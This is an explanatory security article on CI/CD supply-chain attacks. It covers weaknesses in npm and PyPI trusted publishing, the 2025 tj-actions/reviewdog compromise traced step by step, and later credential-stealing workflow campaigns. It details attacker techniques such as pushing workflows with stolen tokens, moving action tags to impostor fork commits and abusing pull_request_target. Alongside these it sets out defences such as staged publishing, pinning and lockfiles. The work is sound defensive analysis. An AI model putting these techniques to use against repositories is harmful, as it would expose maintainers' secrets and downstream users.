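Publishing from GitHub to PyPI or npm involves four steps:

1. A maintainer logs in to the registry and describes the job that may publish the package. The description contains the repository and its owner, the workflow's file name and, optionally, an environment.
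2. When the release workflow runs, its job requests an OIDC token from GitHub. The workflow must give the job the `id-token: write` permission.
3. The job sends this token to the registry, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the claims with the maintainer's description.
4. If they match, the registry issues a short-lived publishing token, and the job uploads the package with it. PyPI's tokens last at most 15 minutes.

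Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) points out that the maintainer's description consists entirely of public information, so even the setup involves no secret.

The table compares what the registries require with what someone who can push a branch can supply.

| Detail of the job | PyPI | npm | Can a pusher supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository and owner | Required | Required | Yes, by pushing to that repository |
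| Workflow file name | Required | Required | Yes, by editing or adding a file with that name |
| Environment | Optional | Optional | Only if the environment's rules admit the job |
| Branch or tag | No such field | No such field | Any branch or tag will do |

npm has tightened some of these checks. It now refuses tokens from jobs that a comment or the `pull_request_target` trigger started, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). The flaw in the title concerned repository names. Until a package's first successful release through trusted publishing, npm checked only the name and ignored GitHub's permanent ID. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and publish. Since October 2026, a new configuration expires unless it publishes successfully within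 48 hours, and that first release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. These changes keep out strangers, but they don't affect someone who can push to the right repository.

### Publishing from an unreviewed branch

Suppose a registry accepts releases from `release.yml` in my-org/my-repo, and the maintainer left the environment blank. A developer pushes a branch with their own version of `release.yml`, which starts on any push and requests an OIDC token. GitHub runs the file and signs a token that contains the correct repository and file name. The registry accepts the token, although nobody has reviewed the branch.

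PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that, by default, anyone who can commit freely to a repository can change when its publishing workflow runs. It advises maintainers to treat a trusted publisher like an API token and keep it from anyone they wouldn't give the token to. npm's documentation recommends approval requirements and protected tags as additional measures.

An attacker used this weakness against Red Hat on June 1, 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that someone used a maintainer's GitHub account to push workflows with the trusted file names to short-lived branches. The rules on main worked, and the attacker never changed that branch. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) reports 32 compromised packages and traces the attack to one GitHub account, which a malicious editor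 extension had compromised. Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, put the packages' combined downloads at about 80,000 a week. BoostSecurity hasn't seen Red Hat's npm settings, but it inferred that they named no environment, since npm accepted releases from arbitrary branches.

As with cloud logins, naming an environment isn't enough, because an attacker can write the same name in their workflow (*The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks*, 2026). The project also has to limit the environment to the main branch on GitHub.

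Limiting an environment to the main branch does not block a job that an attacker starts by pushing to main. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an attack that used such a push, based on findings by the security company CloudSEK. In September 2026, an attacker took over the account of a maintainer of the npm package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp and could push directly to main. The attacker changed the release workflow so that any push to main started it, then changed it again fourteen minutes later so that it could publish without anyone's involvement. The malicious version was the newest one on npm for about 35 minutes.

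A required reviewer could have stopped it, provided the attacker couldn't approve the job or remove the requirement. *The trusted publishing setting* therefore recommends separate accounts for pushing code and for administering the repository, and a third account or a colleague for approving releases. That is a lot of work for someone who maintains a package alone, but if one account can do all three, an attacker who steals it can push code and approve its release.

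Trusted publishing wouldn't have prevented the malicious elementary-data release either, because the project's own release workflow published it. It mainly prevents an attacker with a write token from stealing a long-lived registry credential, and requires them to run a job on GitHub for each malicious release, which leaves a record.

### What build provenance proves

Build provenance is a signed statement of the repository, commit, branch or tag, and workflow that produced a package. npm adds it automatically when a public repository on GitHub or GitLab publishes a public package through trusted publishing. A permanent copy goes into a public log run by Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software.

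Provenance can help investigators work out how an attacker published a malicious package. When malicious versions of Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, appeared in December 2024, provenance showed that the first of them had come through the project's own workflow and not from a stolen API token, which considerably narrowed the search (PyPI, 2024).

Provenance doesn't show that anyone approved the release. The malicious Red Hat packages and the September package all had valid provenance. As CloudSEK put it, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." A user who checked only that a package came from the expected repository would have accepted all of them.

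BoostSecurity recommends also checking the branch. Red Hat's packages would have failed this check because their provenance listed the attacker's temporary branches. The September package would probably have passed because its workflow ran on main. Reading the source at the recorded commit is a stronger check, but it can miss malicious code that enters during the build, as in the Ultralytics case, where the release workflow used files the attacker had altered in the shared cache.

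### Staged publishing

npm introduced a way to separate building a release from publishing it in May 2026. With staged publishing, a job uploads the finished package to a waiting area, where users can't install it. A maintainer then approves it on npm's website or with its command-line tool, and has to pass two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing and limiting the workflow to staging. npm then rejects any attempt by that workflow to publish directly.

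npm's documentation explains that an automated job normally has no convenient way to stop for a person's login, so npm asks for it at approval instead. An OIDC token can't approve a package. Someone who controls the pipeline can therefore put a malicious version in the queue, but they need a maintainer's login to release it. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack completely. It would also have held back the September release, which had passed through main.

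The separation depends on npm's settings for the package. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a package can have several configurations, and a job needs to match only one. If a project adds a configuration that allows only staging but keeps an older one that allows direct publishing, an attacker can write a workflow that matches the older one. Stored tokens can also bypass the queue, so npm recommends a setting that disallows them.

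Since September 3, 2026, new trusted publishing configurations on npm allow only staging, the safer option, unless a maintainer also permits direct publishing. npm left configurations from before May 20 set to direct publishing only so that existing workflows would keep working. Projects that adopted trusted publishing early therefore have to switch to staging themselves.

npm also has a separate permission for changing distribution tags, labels such as "latest" that determine which version people get by default. It is off unless a maintainer turns it on. A pipeline that has it could make an old version with known security flaws the default again, even if it can't publish anything new.

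Staging also relies on the maintainer to check what they approve. They can download and inspect the package, and npm disables the approval button until a malware scan finishes. But a maintainer who expects version 2.3.0 may approve it without checking, and the attacker can choose when to stage a malicious version. According to npm, a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with a single two-factor check, once this feature reaches their account. This makes staging practical for large projects but also makes one bad package easier to miss. An attacker who controls the maintainer's computer may also be able to capture the approval.

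Despite these limits, the attacker now has to defeat two separate systems. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports a similar point from a commenter, pimterry, that the workflow never has a key that can publish by itself. A GitHub environment with a required reviewer offers a similar check for PyPI, but a repository administrator can remove that requirement. With staged publishing, the package's maintainers on npm decide whether to publish, and GitHub's write and admin roles give no control over that decision.

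### Relying on one platform

*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* criticises trusted publishing for concentrating trust. Registries used to depend on the separate credentials of thousands of maintainers, but much of that trust now rests on GitHub Actions, because most trusted releases to the large registries come from there. The article says the registries' guarantee is roughly as strong as the workflow that can request the OIDC token. BoostSecurity quotes the researcher Adnan Khan as saying the arrangement "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token".

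GitHub and PyPI defend short-lived tokens as safer than stored ones. GitHub considers removing long-lived credentials from the pipeline the most important thing a project can do against these attacks. PyPI argues that a token nobody stores is less likely to leak, and that one that expires in minutes gives a thief little time to use it. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* accepts that this is a real improvement.

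Trusted publishing clearly improves protection against somebody who finds an old registry token in a log or on a laptop. It does little against somebody with a GitHub credential that can push workflows, unless the project also restricts the release job. Instead of stealing a stored registry token, that person can run a job that publishes the package.

npm accepts jobs from GitLab and CircleCI as well as GitHub Actions, though not from self-hosted runners. *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* recommends trusted publishing where the platform supports it, but objects to shaming maintainers into switching to GitHub Actions to get it. Switching platforms doesn't remove the problem. PyPI gives nearly the same warning for GitLab, where someone who can commit freely can change when the publishing pipeline runs.

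Some critics would prefer authors to sign their packages, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the discussion InfoQ reports, one commenter said that npm had rejected proposals for this for a decade. Another replied that a compromised build system will sign malicious packages too, and that Linux distributions are safer mainly because fewer people can publish and updates take longer to reach users. An author's signature can protect against a malicious pipeline only if the key is kept outside the pipeline and the author checks what they sign. Staged publishing requires much the same care from maintainers, but they don't have to look after a key.

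## The tj-actions compromise, step by step

In March 2025, an attacker with write access to tj-actions/changed-files, a shared action, used it to collect secrets from other projects' pipelines. The action lists the files that a commit or pull request changes, so a workflow can, for example, test only the affected part of a project. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The attacker had started three months earlier in a repository for SpotBugs, a Java bug-finding tool, and had gone through two more repositories before reaching changed-files.

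Investigators traced the attack backwards. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, by Gil, Hahami and colleagues, described the later steps in March 2025 and added the earlier SpotBugs steps on April 2. The table lists the steps in the order they happened, with times in UTC.

| When | Where | What the attacker held | What it let them do | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 6, 2024 | spotbugs/sonar-findbugs | An ordinary GitHub account | Run code in a workflow by opening a pull request | A SpotBugs maintainer's PAT |
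| March 11, 2025, 10:50 | spotbugs/spotbugs | The SpotBugs maintainer's PAT | Invite a new member | An account with write access |
| March 11, 10:52 | spotbugs/spotbugs | The invited account | Push a workflow that read the repository's secrets | A reviewdog maintainer's PAT |
| March 11, 18:42 | reviewdog/action-setup | The reviewdog maintainer's PAT | Move the tag v1 | The tj-actions bot's PAT |
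| By March 14, 15:10 | tj-actions/changed-files | The tj-actions bot's PAT | Move a tag that Coinbase used | A write token for coinbase/agentkit |
| March 14, 16:57 | tj-actions/changed-files | The tj-actions bot's PAT | Move every version tag | Secrets printed in the logs of at least 218 repositories |

### From SpotBugs to reviewdog

On November 28, 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer was having trouble with part of a pipeline and changed a workflow in sonar-findbugs to use their own personal access token (PAT). Eight days later, the attacker opened a pull request from a fork. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran a build script that the pull request had changed, which gave the attacker the token.

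The PAT also worked in the main SpotBugs repository, where it could invite new members. This is why GitHub advises against putting a personal token in a workflow. A deploy key for sonar-findbugs would have worked only in that repository.

The attacker then waited three months. Gil and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been watching for a valuable project to adopt changed-files. This is a guess, based on Coinbase's agentkit adopting it only on March 7, four days before the attack resumed. Whatever the reason for the delay, the token would have expired before March 11 if the maintainer had created it for this workflow with a 90-day limit.

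On that day the attacker used the PAT to invite a disposable account to the main repository. Two minutes later, the new account pushed a branch with a workflow that ran on the push and read all the repository's secrets. The branch existed for about one second. GitHub ran the workflow without requiring a pull request, so no one had a chance to review it. GitHub would have withheld any secret stored in an environment limited to the main branch.

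One of the secrets was a PAT belonging to a developer who worked on both SpotBugs and reviewdog, a project for automated code review. Gil and colleagues estimate that the token gave access to spotbugs/spotbugs and reviewdog/action-setup, an action that installs reviewdog on a runner. So reviewdog's security depended on a secret in another project's repository, where reviewdog's owner could not protect it.

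### reviewdog's automatic invitations

Investigators first suspected a different entry point. According to a statement from reviewdog's maintainers, summarised by Sharma (2025) in *reviewdog GitHub Actions are compromised*, the project automatically invited people who contributed to its action repositories to join a team with write access to them. At the time of the attack, the team had 118 members, who could change the actions that other projects ran but not the main reviewdog program.

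The maintainers thought the attacker had either joined reviewdog through an invitation or taken over a member's account. Wiz's *New GitHub Action supply chain attack* (2025) confirmed in a March 21 update that the attacker had compromised an existing member's account, and the SpotBugs findings explain how.

The invitations therefore weren't how the attacker got in, but they had made reviewdog much easier to attack. Each of the 118 members might have had tokens on a laptop or in other projects' pipelines, and one suitable token was enough to move a tag. Most of them probably didn't need write access, since they could have kept contributing from forks. According to Sharma, the maintainers turned off the invitations, removed write access from most contributors, and replaced or revoked their own and their bots' PATs.

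### How a moved tag reaches other people's secrets

A workflow that uses reviewdog's action might contain this line:

```yaml
- uses: reviewdog/action-setup@v1
```

On every run, GitHub fetches whatever commit v1 points to in the action's repository. Anyone with write access to action-setup can move v1 to another commit, unless the project has a rule against it. The new code then runs as a step in the user's job, on the same machine as the job's GITHUB_TOKEN and any other secrets the job uses. Nobody has pushed to the user's repository, so its branch rules, code owners and push rulesets don't apply.

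The attacker pointed the v1 tag of `reviewdog/action-setup` to malicious code at 18:42 on March 11. The tag was restored to clean code at 20:31, and Wiz thinks the attacker may have restored it after achieving a narrow goal. Between those times, a tj-actions/changed-files pipeline ran. It used a related action, tj-actions/eslint-changed-files, which used `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`. The job also had the PAT of the bot account that maintained the tj-actions repositories, and the malicious code stole it.

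The changed-files project used reviewdog only in its own pipeline, so people who used changed-files on March 11 didn't run reviewdog's code in their own jobs, and a complete list of the actions in their workflows wouldn't have included it. But that pipeline had a token that could be used to change the code they would run three days later. To find out who could affect their secrets, they would have had to examine the pipelines of the actions they used as well as the actions themselves.

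Gil and colleagues tried to map the repositories that depended on action-setup, either directly or through other actions. They found 3,047 public repositories that depended on it directly. They then traced the actions that depended on it, and the actions that depended on those. At the third level, the actions they found had 159,986 dependent repositories. These are projects an attacker might have reached, not victims, and the count excludes private repositories.

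In Miller's terms, the tj-actions bot had no permission at Coinbase, but it had authority there, because Coinbase's pipeline ran whatever the bot tagged. An attacker who moves a tag gets the credentials available to jobs that use the action, but can't get a secret used only in a separate deployment job unless one of those credentials gives access to it.

### A commit that exists only in a fork

The attacker pushed the malicious reviewdog code to a fork, which requires only a GitHub account. The code was never on a branch of reviewdog's own repository. GitHub stores a repository and its forks together, so someone who knows the hash of a commit in a fork can fetch that commit through the original repository's address. GitHub's website shows a warning that the commit doesn't belong to any branch of that repository, but a workflow can still use it.

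A tag can also point to one of these commits, but moving the tag requires write access. The attacker used the stolen PAT to point v1 at the code in the fork. Snyk, a security company, likewise concludes that the attacker could not have carried out the changed-files attack without write access to that repository.

Branch protection does little here because the commit never has to enter a protected branch. A tag ruleset could have stopped the attacker from moving v1 if the stolen account couldn't bypass it. reviewdog would still have had to let someone move v1 for ordinary updates, but it could have limited that permission to a few people instead of 118.

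Houwing reports that Chainguard, a software security company, had already demonstrated in 2023 how a workflow could refer to a commit from a fork as if it belonged to the original action. Chainguard called such a commit an "impostor commit".

Accounts differ on how the final malicious commit got into changed-files. StepSecurity, the security company that discovered the attack, reported that the attacker created it outside the repository. Gil and colleagues originally reported that the attacker added it to a genuine pull request from Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies, and that the project then merged the pull request automatically. Requiring a person to approve that merge might have kept the commit off the main branch, but it wouldn't have prevented the attacker from pointing the tags at the commit.

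### Coinbase, then every user

Before moving every tag, the attacker prepared a version of changed-files specifically for agentkit, Coinbase's toolkit for letting AI agents carry out cryptocurrency transactions. An agentkit workflow used changed-files at the tag v39. At 15:10 on March 14, the workflow ran the malicious version and leaked a token with write permission to the agentkit repository.

Coinbase removed the workflow at 16:37, after a security report. It told Gil and colleagues that the attack had caused no damage to agentkit or any other Coinbase asset. They also report that the attacker couldn't use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages.

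The leaked token was probably the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, because the workflow ran with write permission for everything in the repository. If so, the token expired when the job ended, which may have left the attacker very little time to use it. The workflow's permissions were still a serious risk. An action that lists changed files normally needs only read access, and a read-only token would have been of little use to the attacker because the code was already public.

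At 16:57, twenty minutes after Coinbase removed its workflow, the attacker moved the rest of the tags. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, counted 361 tagged versions pointing to one malicious commit. Any workflow that referred to the action by a version tag now printed its job's secrets in the run log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. GitHub's masking missed the secrets because of the form in which they were printed.

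StepSecurity detected the change the same day and found no evidence that the code sent secrets to an outside server. It remains unclear why, after months of quiet work, the attacker printed secrets in thousands of logs, which was bound to attract attention. Endor Labs, another security company, thought the attacker probably wanted to compromise packages built by the affected projects, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Tj-actions Supply Chain Attack Traced Back to Single GitHub Token Compromise*. This fits the earlier steps, in which the attacker used stolen tokens to get into further repositories, but it doesn't explain why the attacker left the secrets where everyone could find them.

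### How many repositories leaked secrets

The action was used in 23,000 repositories, and early reports suggested that the attack could have compromised all of them. Endor Labs later looked for repositories that had actually leaked secrets.

| Repositories | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the action, according to early reports | About 23,000 |
| Referred to the action, according to Endor Labs | 5,416 |
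| Ran a workflow with it during the attack | 614 |
| Leaked secrets in their logs | 218 |

The first two numbers probably come from different ways of counting users. The larger drop, from 5,416 to 614, occurred because most of these repositories didn't run their workflows during the attack. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* quotes Endor Labs on why many of the 614 didn't leak secrets either. Some had pinned the action to a commit, and others had run it before the attacker moved all the tags.

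GitGuardian counted 1,104 workflow runs during the attack, of which 276 had signs of exploitation. This is consistent with a count of 218 repositories, because one repository can run a workflow several times.

Most of the leaked credentials were GitHub tokens that expired within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought*. The repositories also leaked npm, Docker and Amazon Web Services credentials. These can work until somebody revokes them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed personal access tokens and private keys among the exposed secrets in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025).

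The count of 218 probably doesn't include private repositories, because outsiders can't examine their logs. Those logs may have contained secrets too, though only people with access to the repository could have read them.

The number is a fair estimate of the publicly visible damage, but it understates what the attacker could have done with the stolen PAT. CISA's window for affected runs ends at noon on March 15, less than a day after the attacker moved all the tags. If the attacker had sent the secrets to a server instead of printing them, the attack might have lasted longer and affected many more of the action's users.

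### Trivy's version tags

An attacker did much the same to Trivy, the security scanner whose compromise led to the malicious litellm releases. In late February 2026, they used a `pull_request_target` workflow in the repository of Trivy's GitHub action to steal credentials. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, cleaned up but didn't replace every credential at once. About three weeks later, the attacker used tokens from the first theft to move 76 of the action's 77 version tags to code that stole credentials.

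Even users who had deliberately stayed on an old version they knew was safe ran the malicious code. Unless the project has protected it, a tag such as v0.20.0 is as easy to move as v1, even though it looks more dependable.

The second theft also shows why a project has to find every credential that a compromised job could reach and revoke them all before the attacker can use one to get another. The first stolen PAT belonged to SpotBugs, so replacing only the tj-actions bot's PAT would have left the attacker with a way back in. GitHub contacted the SpotBugs maintainer, who then replaced their tokens on March 21, a week after the attack on changed-files became public.

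### Pinning and nested actions

The usual advice after these attacks is to pin actions to an exact commit. According to Houwing, GitHub has accepted only full-length hashes for this since 2021. Pinning protected some users of changed-files, but GitGuardian found that only 30% of the references to the action in its data used a pinned commit.

Pinning an action to a commit doesn't pin other actions that it calls by tag. Five other reviewdog actions used `reviewdog/action-setup@v1` internally. OSV's *GHSA-qmg3-hpqr-gqvc* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, warns that the attack compromised those actions "regardless of version or pinning method". If a workflow pinned reviewdog/action-typos to a commit, the hash fixed the contents of action-typos, including the line that refers to v1. But GitHub still looked up v1 on every run, so the workflow would have run the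 malicious code.

The same problem affected tj-actions. Even if its pipeline had pinned eslint-changed-files to a commit, that action would still have fetched `reviewdog/action-setup@v1`, and the attacker could still have taken the bot's PAT. tj-actions would also have had to pin the reference inside eslint-changed-files. It could have done so because it controlled both repositories, but most people who use an action can't edit it.

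A hash also doesn't prove that an action's maintainers accepted the code. A contributor could propose an "update" that replaces the hash with one for a malicious commit that exists only in a fork. The action's name in the workflow would stay the same, so a reviewer would have to check whether the new commit belongs to one of the action's own branches.

Wiz also recommends using GitHub's option to allow only approved actions. This reduces the number of outside projects that can affect a pipeline, but many organisations would have approved changed-files because it was popular and had no obvious problem. An approved action can still change unless the organisation also pins it to a specific commit.

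### Immutable releases

An action's maintainers can protect everyone who uses it by making their releases immutable, while users who pin the action protect only their own workflows. If all 361 versions of changed-files had been immutable releases, the attacker couldn't have moved their tags.

tj-actions would have had to turn the setting on before publishing them. The setting also doesn't suit a tag such as v1, which maintainers move on purpose so that users get fixes automatically. reviewdog's v1 was the tag that mattered in the first attack on a shared action. Users would have had to switch to exact versions, and then update them regularly.

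Users who upgraded could still get malicious code if the attacker published a new release. In its March 2026 roadmap, GitHub said it was moving action publishing from changeable references towards immutable releases with stricter requirements. It wants a central point where it can detect and block malicious code, but it gave no date.

### Workflow lockfiles

GitHub's workflow lockfiles record a commit for nested actions too. GitHub (2026) released a public preview on October 14 and made the feature generally available two weeks later on its Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. The March roadmap had proposed a section inside each workflow, but GitHub put the information in a separate file, `.github/workflows/actions.lock`.

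A developer creates the lockfile with an extension to GitHub's command-line tool. The extension records commits for reusable workflows as well as actions, and GitHub then requires the lockfile to cover all the workflow's dependencies.

In *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), a developer describes converting a workflow that already used pinned actions. Before the change, one of its lines looked like this:

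```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@3d3c42e5aac5ba805825da76410c181273ba90b1 # v7.0.1
```

Afterwards, the line contained a readable version, and the lockfile held the commit:

```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v7.0.1
```

If this feature had existed in March 2025, it could have stopped the attack at tj-actions. A lockfile made before March 11 would have recorded a clean commit of action-setup, even though the pipeline used it only through eslint-changed-files. The job would have run that commit even while v1 pointed to the malicious one, so the attacker would not have obtained the bot's PAT. A lockfile in agentkit could also have kept it on the version of changed-files that Coinbase had adopted on March 7.

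Projects can adopt lockfiles one workflow at a time, and administrators can enforce them with the "Require lockfile" policy. In *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応* (songmu, 2026), a developer sees no reason for users not to adopt lockfiles, but notes that some rules for action publishers are still under discussion.

songmu also describes an easy mistake with actions and reusable workflows kept in the same repository. Developers have usually referred to them with a path that begins with `./`, which points to the files currently on the runner. A new form, `$/`, takes them from the commit of the workflow that calls them, so that its lockfile applies correctly. A project that locks its workflows but keeps the old form may have less protection than it expects.

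A lockfile doesn't show whether the recorded code is safe. If a developer had created or updated one while the tags pointed to malicious commits, the lockfile would have kept pointing to those commits after the maintainers repaired the tags. GitHub therefore advises people to review dependencies before locking them. When Dependabot proposes an update, it changes the lockfile in the same pull request. According to songmu, Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. That is longer than either malicious tag change lasted in March 2025, but the delay may not help if a developer locks an old version whose tag has just moved.

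An action can also download other software when it runs. As part of their repairs, reviewdog's maintainers pinned the scripts that install reviewdog, as well as the actions they used. GitHub describes lockfiles as covering actions and reusable workflows, so a download like this could presumably change without any change to the lockfile.

No form of pinning would have stopped the attacker at SpotBugs, because the invited account pushed its own workflow to its own branch and read the secrets without compromising a third-party action.

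## Campaigns that pushed workflows with stolen tokens

At SpotBugs, an attacker with write access pushed one workflow and read the repository's secrets. Since September 2025, other attackers have automated this technique and used it on hundreds or thousands of repositories at a time. They pushed workflows using stolen credentials with write access, and GitHub ran the jobs, so the attacks didn't depend on an insecure `pull_request_target` workflow or a compromised action.

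### GhostAction in 2025

GitGuardian (2025) uncovered the first of these campaigns, GhostAction, on September 5, 2025, while investigating the Python package FastUUID. Three days earlier, someone using a maintainer's account had pushed a workflow that sent the project's PyPI token to an outside server. The same account had pushed similar workflows to at least five other public repositories and, by GitGuardian's estimate, ten private ones.

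The attacker had to name each secret in the workflow, and found the names in the project's own workflows. GitGuardian then searched its records of GitHub commits for the same pattern and found 327 affected users, 817 repositories and 3,325 leaked secrets, or about four per repository. The most common were Docker Hub credentials (for a registry of container images), GitHub tokens and npm tokens.

Some affected developers confirmed that attackers were already using stolen secrets, including AWS keys and database credentials. GitGuardian found no malicious package releases, although it considered 24 packages on npm and PyPI at risk. The attacker had held FastUUID's publishing token for three days without using it, even though widely used projects such as litellm depend on that package.

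On September 9, the attacker pushed about 500 more commits. Only 14 of the repositories were new, and most of the others had already received the first workflow, so at least some of the stolen credentials evidently still worked. If an owner deletes a malicious workflow but doesn't revoke the token used to push it, the attacker can push another.

### Megalodon and Hades

Another attacker worked much faster on May 18, 2026, in a campaign called Megalodon. Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* reports that SafeDep, a software security company, found 5,718 malicious commits pushed to 5,561 repositories in six hours. The attacker used compromised PATs or deploy keys, according to SafeDep's findings in The Hacker News (2026). If deploy keys pushed some of the workflows, this is further evidence that GitHub's separate permission for workflow files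 doesn't restrict SSH keys.

Many of the credentials probably came from developers' computers. Hudson Rock, a security company, linked the campaign to infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and tokens from infected machines. It matched such infections to 331 of the usernames associated with the affected repositories, just over a third of the total. A match doesn't prove that the infection supplied the token, and the remaining users may have lost theirs in another way.

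Sharma (2026), in *Introducing Secret Exfiltration Protection for GitHub Actions*, says that none of Megalodon's targets had a branch rule requiring review, so the attacker could push to them directly. The attacker may not have chosen them for that reason. GitHub would have rejected the same push to a protected branch, so the repository would not have been counted.

Required review wouldn't have stopped Hades, a campaign that followed in June. Its malware created a temporary branch in each repository, pushed a workflow to it, and collected the secrets without opening a pull request. Storing the secrets in an environment limited to main would have kept them from those jobs, but not from Megalodon's, because the victims' main branches accepted the attacker's push.

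Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells another defence, a policy that cancels a run if a changed workflow on a non-default branch tries to use secrets without approval. The policy resembles the scoped secrets that GitHub has promised. It would have blocked Hades but doesn't cover the default branch.

### GhostAction's return

GhostAction resumed at the end of August 2026. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) gives three security companies' counts, which look very different at first.

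| Company | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | August 31 to September 30 | 373 users and organisations | 772, all public |
| StepSecurity | October 8 | 2 | 345 |
| Socket | October 7 to 9 | More than 500 | Tens of thousands |

GitGuardian's count ended a week before the surge in October. StepSecurity examined two prominent accounts, those of the game engine pyxel's author and the original author of athenadriver, an Uber project. The attacker used the first to push to 27 repositories and the second to push to 318 in 16 minutes. Socket searched for the same workflow across GitHub, so its total presumably includes StepSecurity's 345. Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026) has only "hundreds" in its title, which suggests the count grew as the researchers kept searching.

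GitGuardian also counted 2,577 secrets that the workflows targeted in September. A workflow can target a secret without obtaining it, for example if the job never runs. The two GitGuardian figures are therefore not evidence that the attacker stole fewer secrets in 2026 than in 2025.

The October attacker doesn't seem to have chosen projects for their value. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) reports that even repositories inactive for a decade received the workflow. An inactive repository is still worth attacking if its secrets still work. Uber's repository was exposed because one person's account still had write access, which is a good reason to review old collaborators as well as old tokens.

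The new version also searched each repository's files and full history for credentials that developers had committed by accident, including ones they had later deleted. Anyone can search a public repository this way without a token, but the pushed job let the attacker search the history of private ones too.

Socket confirmed that the workflow had run in some of the affected repositories, and on October 9 it was still on the default branches Socket examined. Socket had found no resulting malicious releases on PyPI or crates.io, the Rust package registry. Later that month, *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) described Gheist and Testmetest, two more campaigns based on stolen developer credentials.

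### wfx-loot

The largest campaign with detailed counts, wfx-loot, began around 12:45 UTC on November 10, 2026. Its name comes from Aikido's *wfx-loot campaign pushes CI secret stealer to tens of thousands of repositories*. The attacker first tested whether each stolen credential had write access by creating a branch in the target repository and opening a harmless-looking pull request from it. In some of the repositories, the attacker then pushed a script that collected secrets and cloud credentials.

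StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* confirms that the attack did not exploit a flaw in GitHub Actions. The attacker had valid tokens for real developers and bots, including personal access tokens (PATs). Some of the tokens came from the hosting company Fly.io's GitHub App, which developers had authorised to act for them. StepSecurity linked 173 test pull requests from 19 accounts to this app, but found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io and couldn't establish how the attacker got the tokens.

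The script usually reached the pipeline through direct poisoned pipeline execution, in which the attacker edits the workflow file itself. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that SafeDep found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories, 7,309 of which had the script in an existing workflow. In another 771, the attacker used npm's installation scripts. StepSecurity also found copies in shell scripts that a pipeline already ran. These last two methods are the indirect form, and they work even with a token that can't change workflow files.

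The table shows how the number of repositories fell at each stage.

| Stage | Counted by | Repositories | Share of those tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a test pull request | Aikido | 61,764 | 100% |
| Received malicious commits on the default branch | SafeDep | 8,093 | 13% |
| Are known to have run the script | Aikido | At least 1,835 | 3% |

Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts, so each reached about 13 repositories on average. The number probably varied widely between accounts, since one account in the October campaign could push to 318 repositories.

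About 17% of the test pull requests (10,431) went to repositories that the compromised account didn't own but could access as a collaborator or through an organisation. A project's owner can therefore have secure credentials and still lose the project's secrets because a colleague's computer was infected. According to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*, the compromised accounts included some belonging to Fortune 100 organisations, the US General Services Administration and the French government.

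Few people seem to have noticed the test pull requests. StepSecurity found about 90% of them still open on November 12. The Hacker News reports that 92% were still open in repositories the accounts didn't own, where other people could presumably have seen them. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) applies the 92% to all the test pull requests, which supports the same conclusion.

The attack also spread malicious code into one Packagist package and two versions of a Go module because their projects published new versions automatically. In the Go module, the code was only in a workflow file, which Go never runs when it builds the program. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that Aikido's researchers thought these releases might be a side effect. Similarly, in Megalodon, Tiledesk's maintainers unknowingly published npm packages from a poisoned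 repository, according to TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack*.

### Why so few repositories ran the script

The 3% figure appears to understate the attack's success rate, because the attacker doesn't appear to have pushed the script to most of the repositories tested. Dividing the 1,835 known runs by SafeDep's 8,093 repositories gives a rate of about 23%. This is a rough estimate, because the two companies searched in different ways and SafeDep looked only at default branches.

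StepSecurity says the attacker pushed the script only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it to run. The test pull request had already shown that the token could create a branch. But the main branch might have required a review, the token might have lacked permission to change workflows, or the project might have disabled GitHub Actions. Many personal repositories have no workflows. An attacker could add one, but a repository that has never had a pipeline is unlikely to contain secrets.

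Timing may also explain some of the gap. When the researchers published their counts on November 12, new test pull requests were still appearing every few minutes, so the attacker may not have finished with the repositories already tested.

The number of known runs is also a minimum, because the attacker deleted many runs and their logs, often leaving only a missing number in the project's run history. Researchers can miss such a run, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

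The script had settings for private repositories, so it may have run in places that outside researchers can't see. The campaign's total size could therefore be much larger than any of these figures. But private repositories can't explain why only 3% of the 61,764 tested repositories are known to have run the script, because the tested ones were public.

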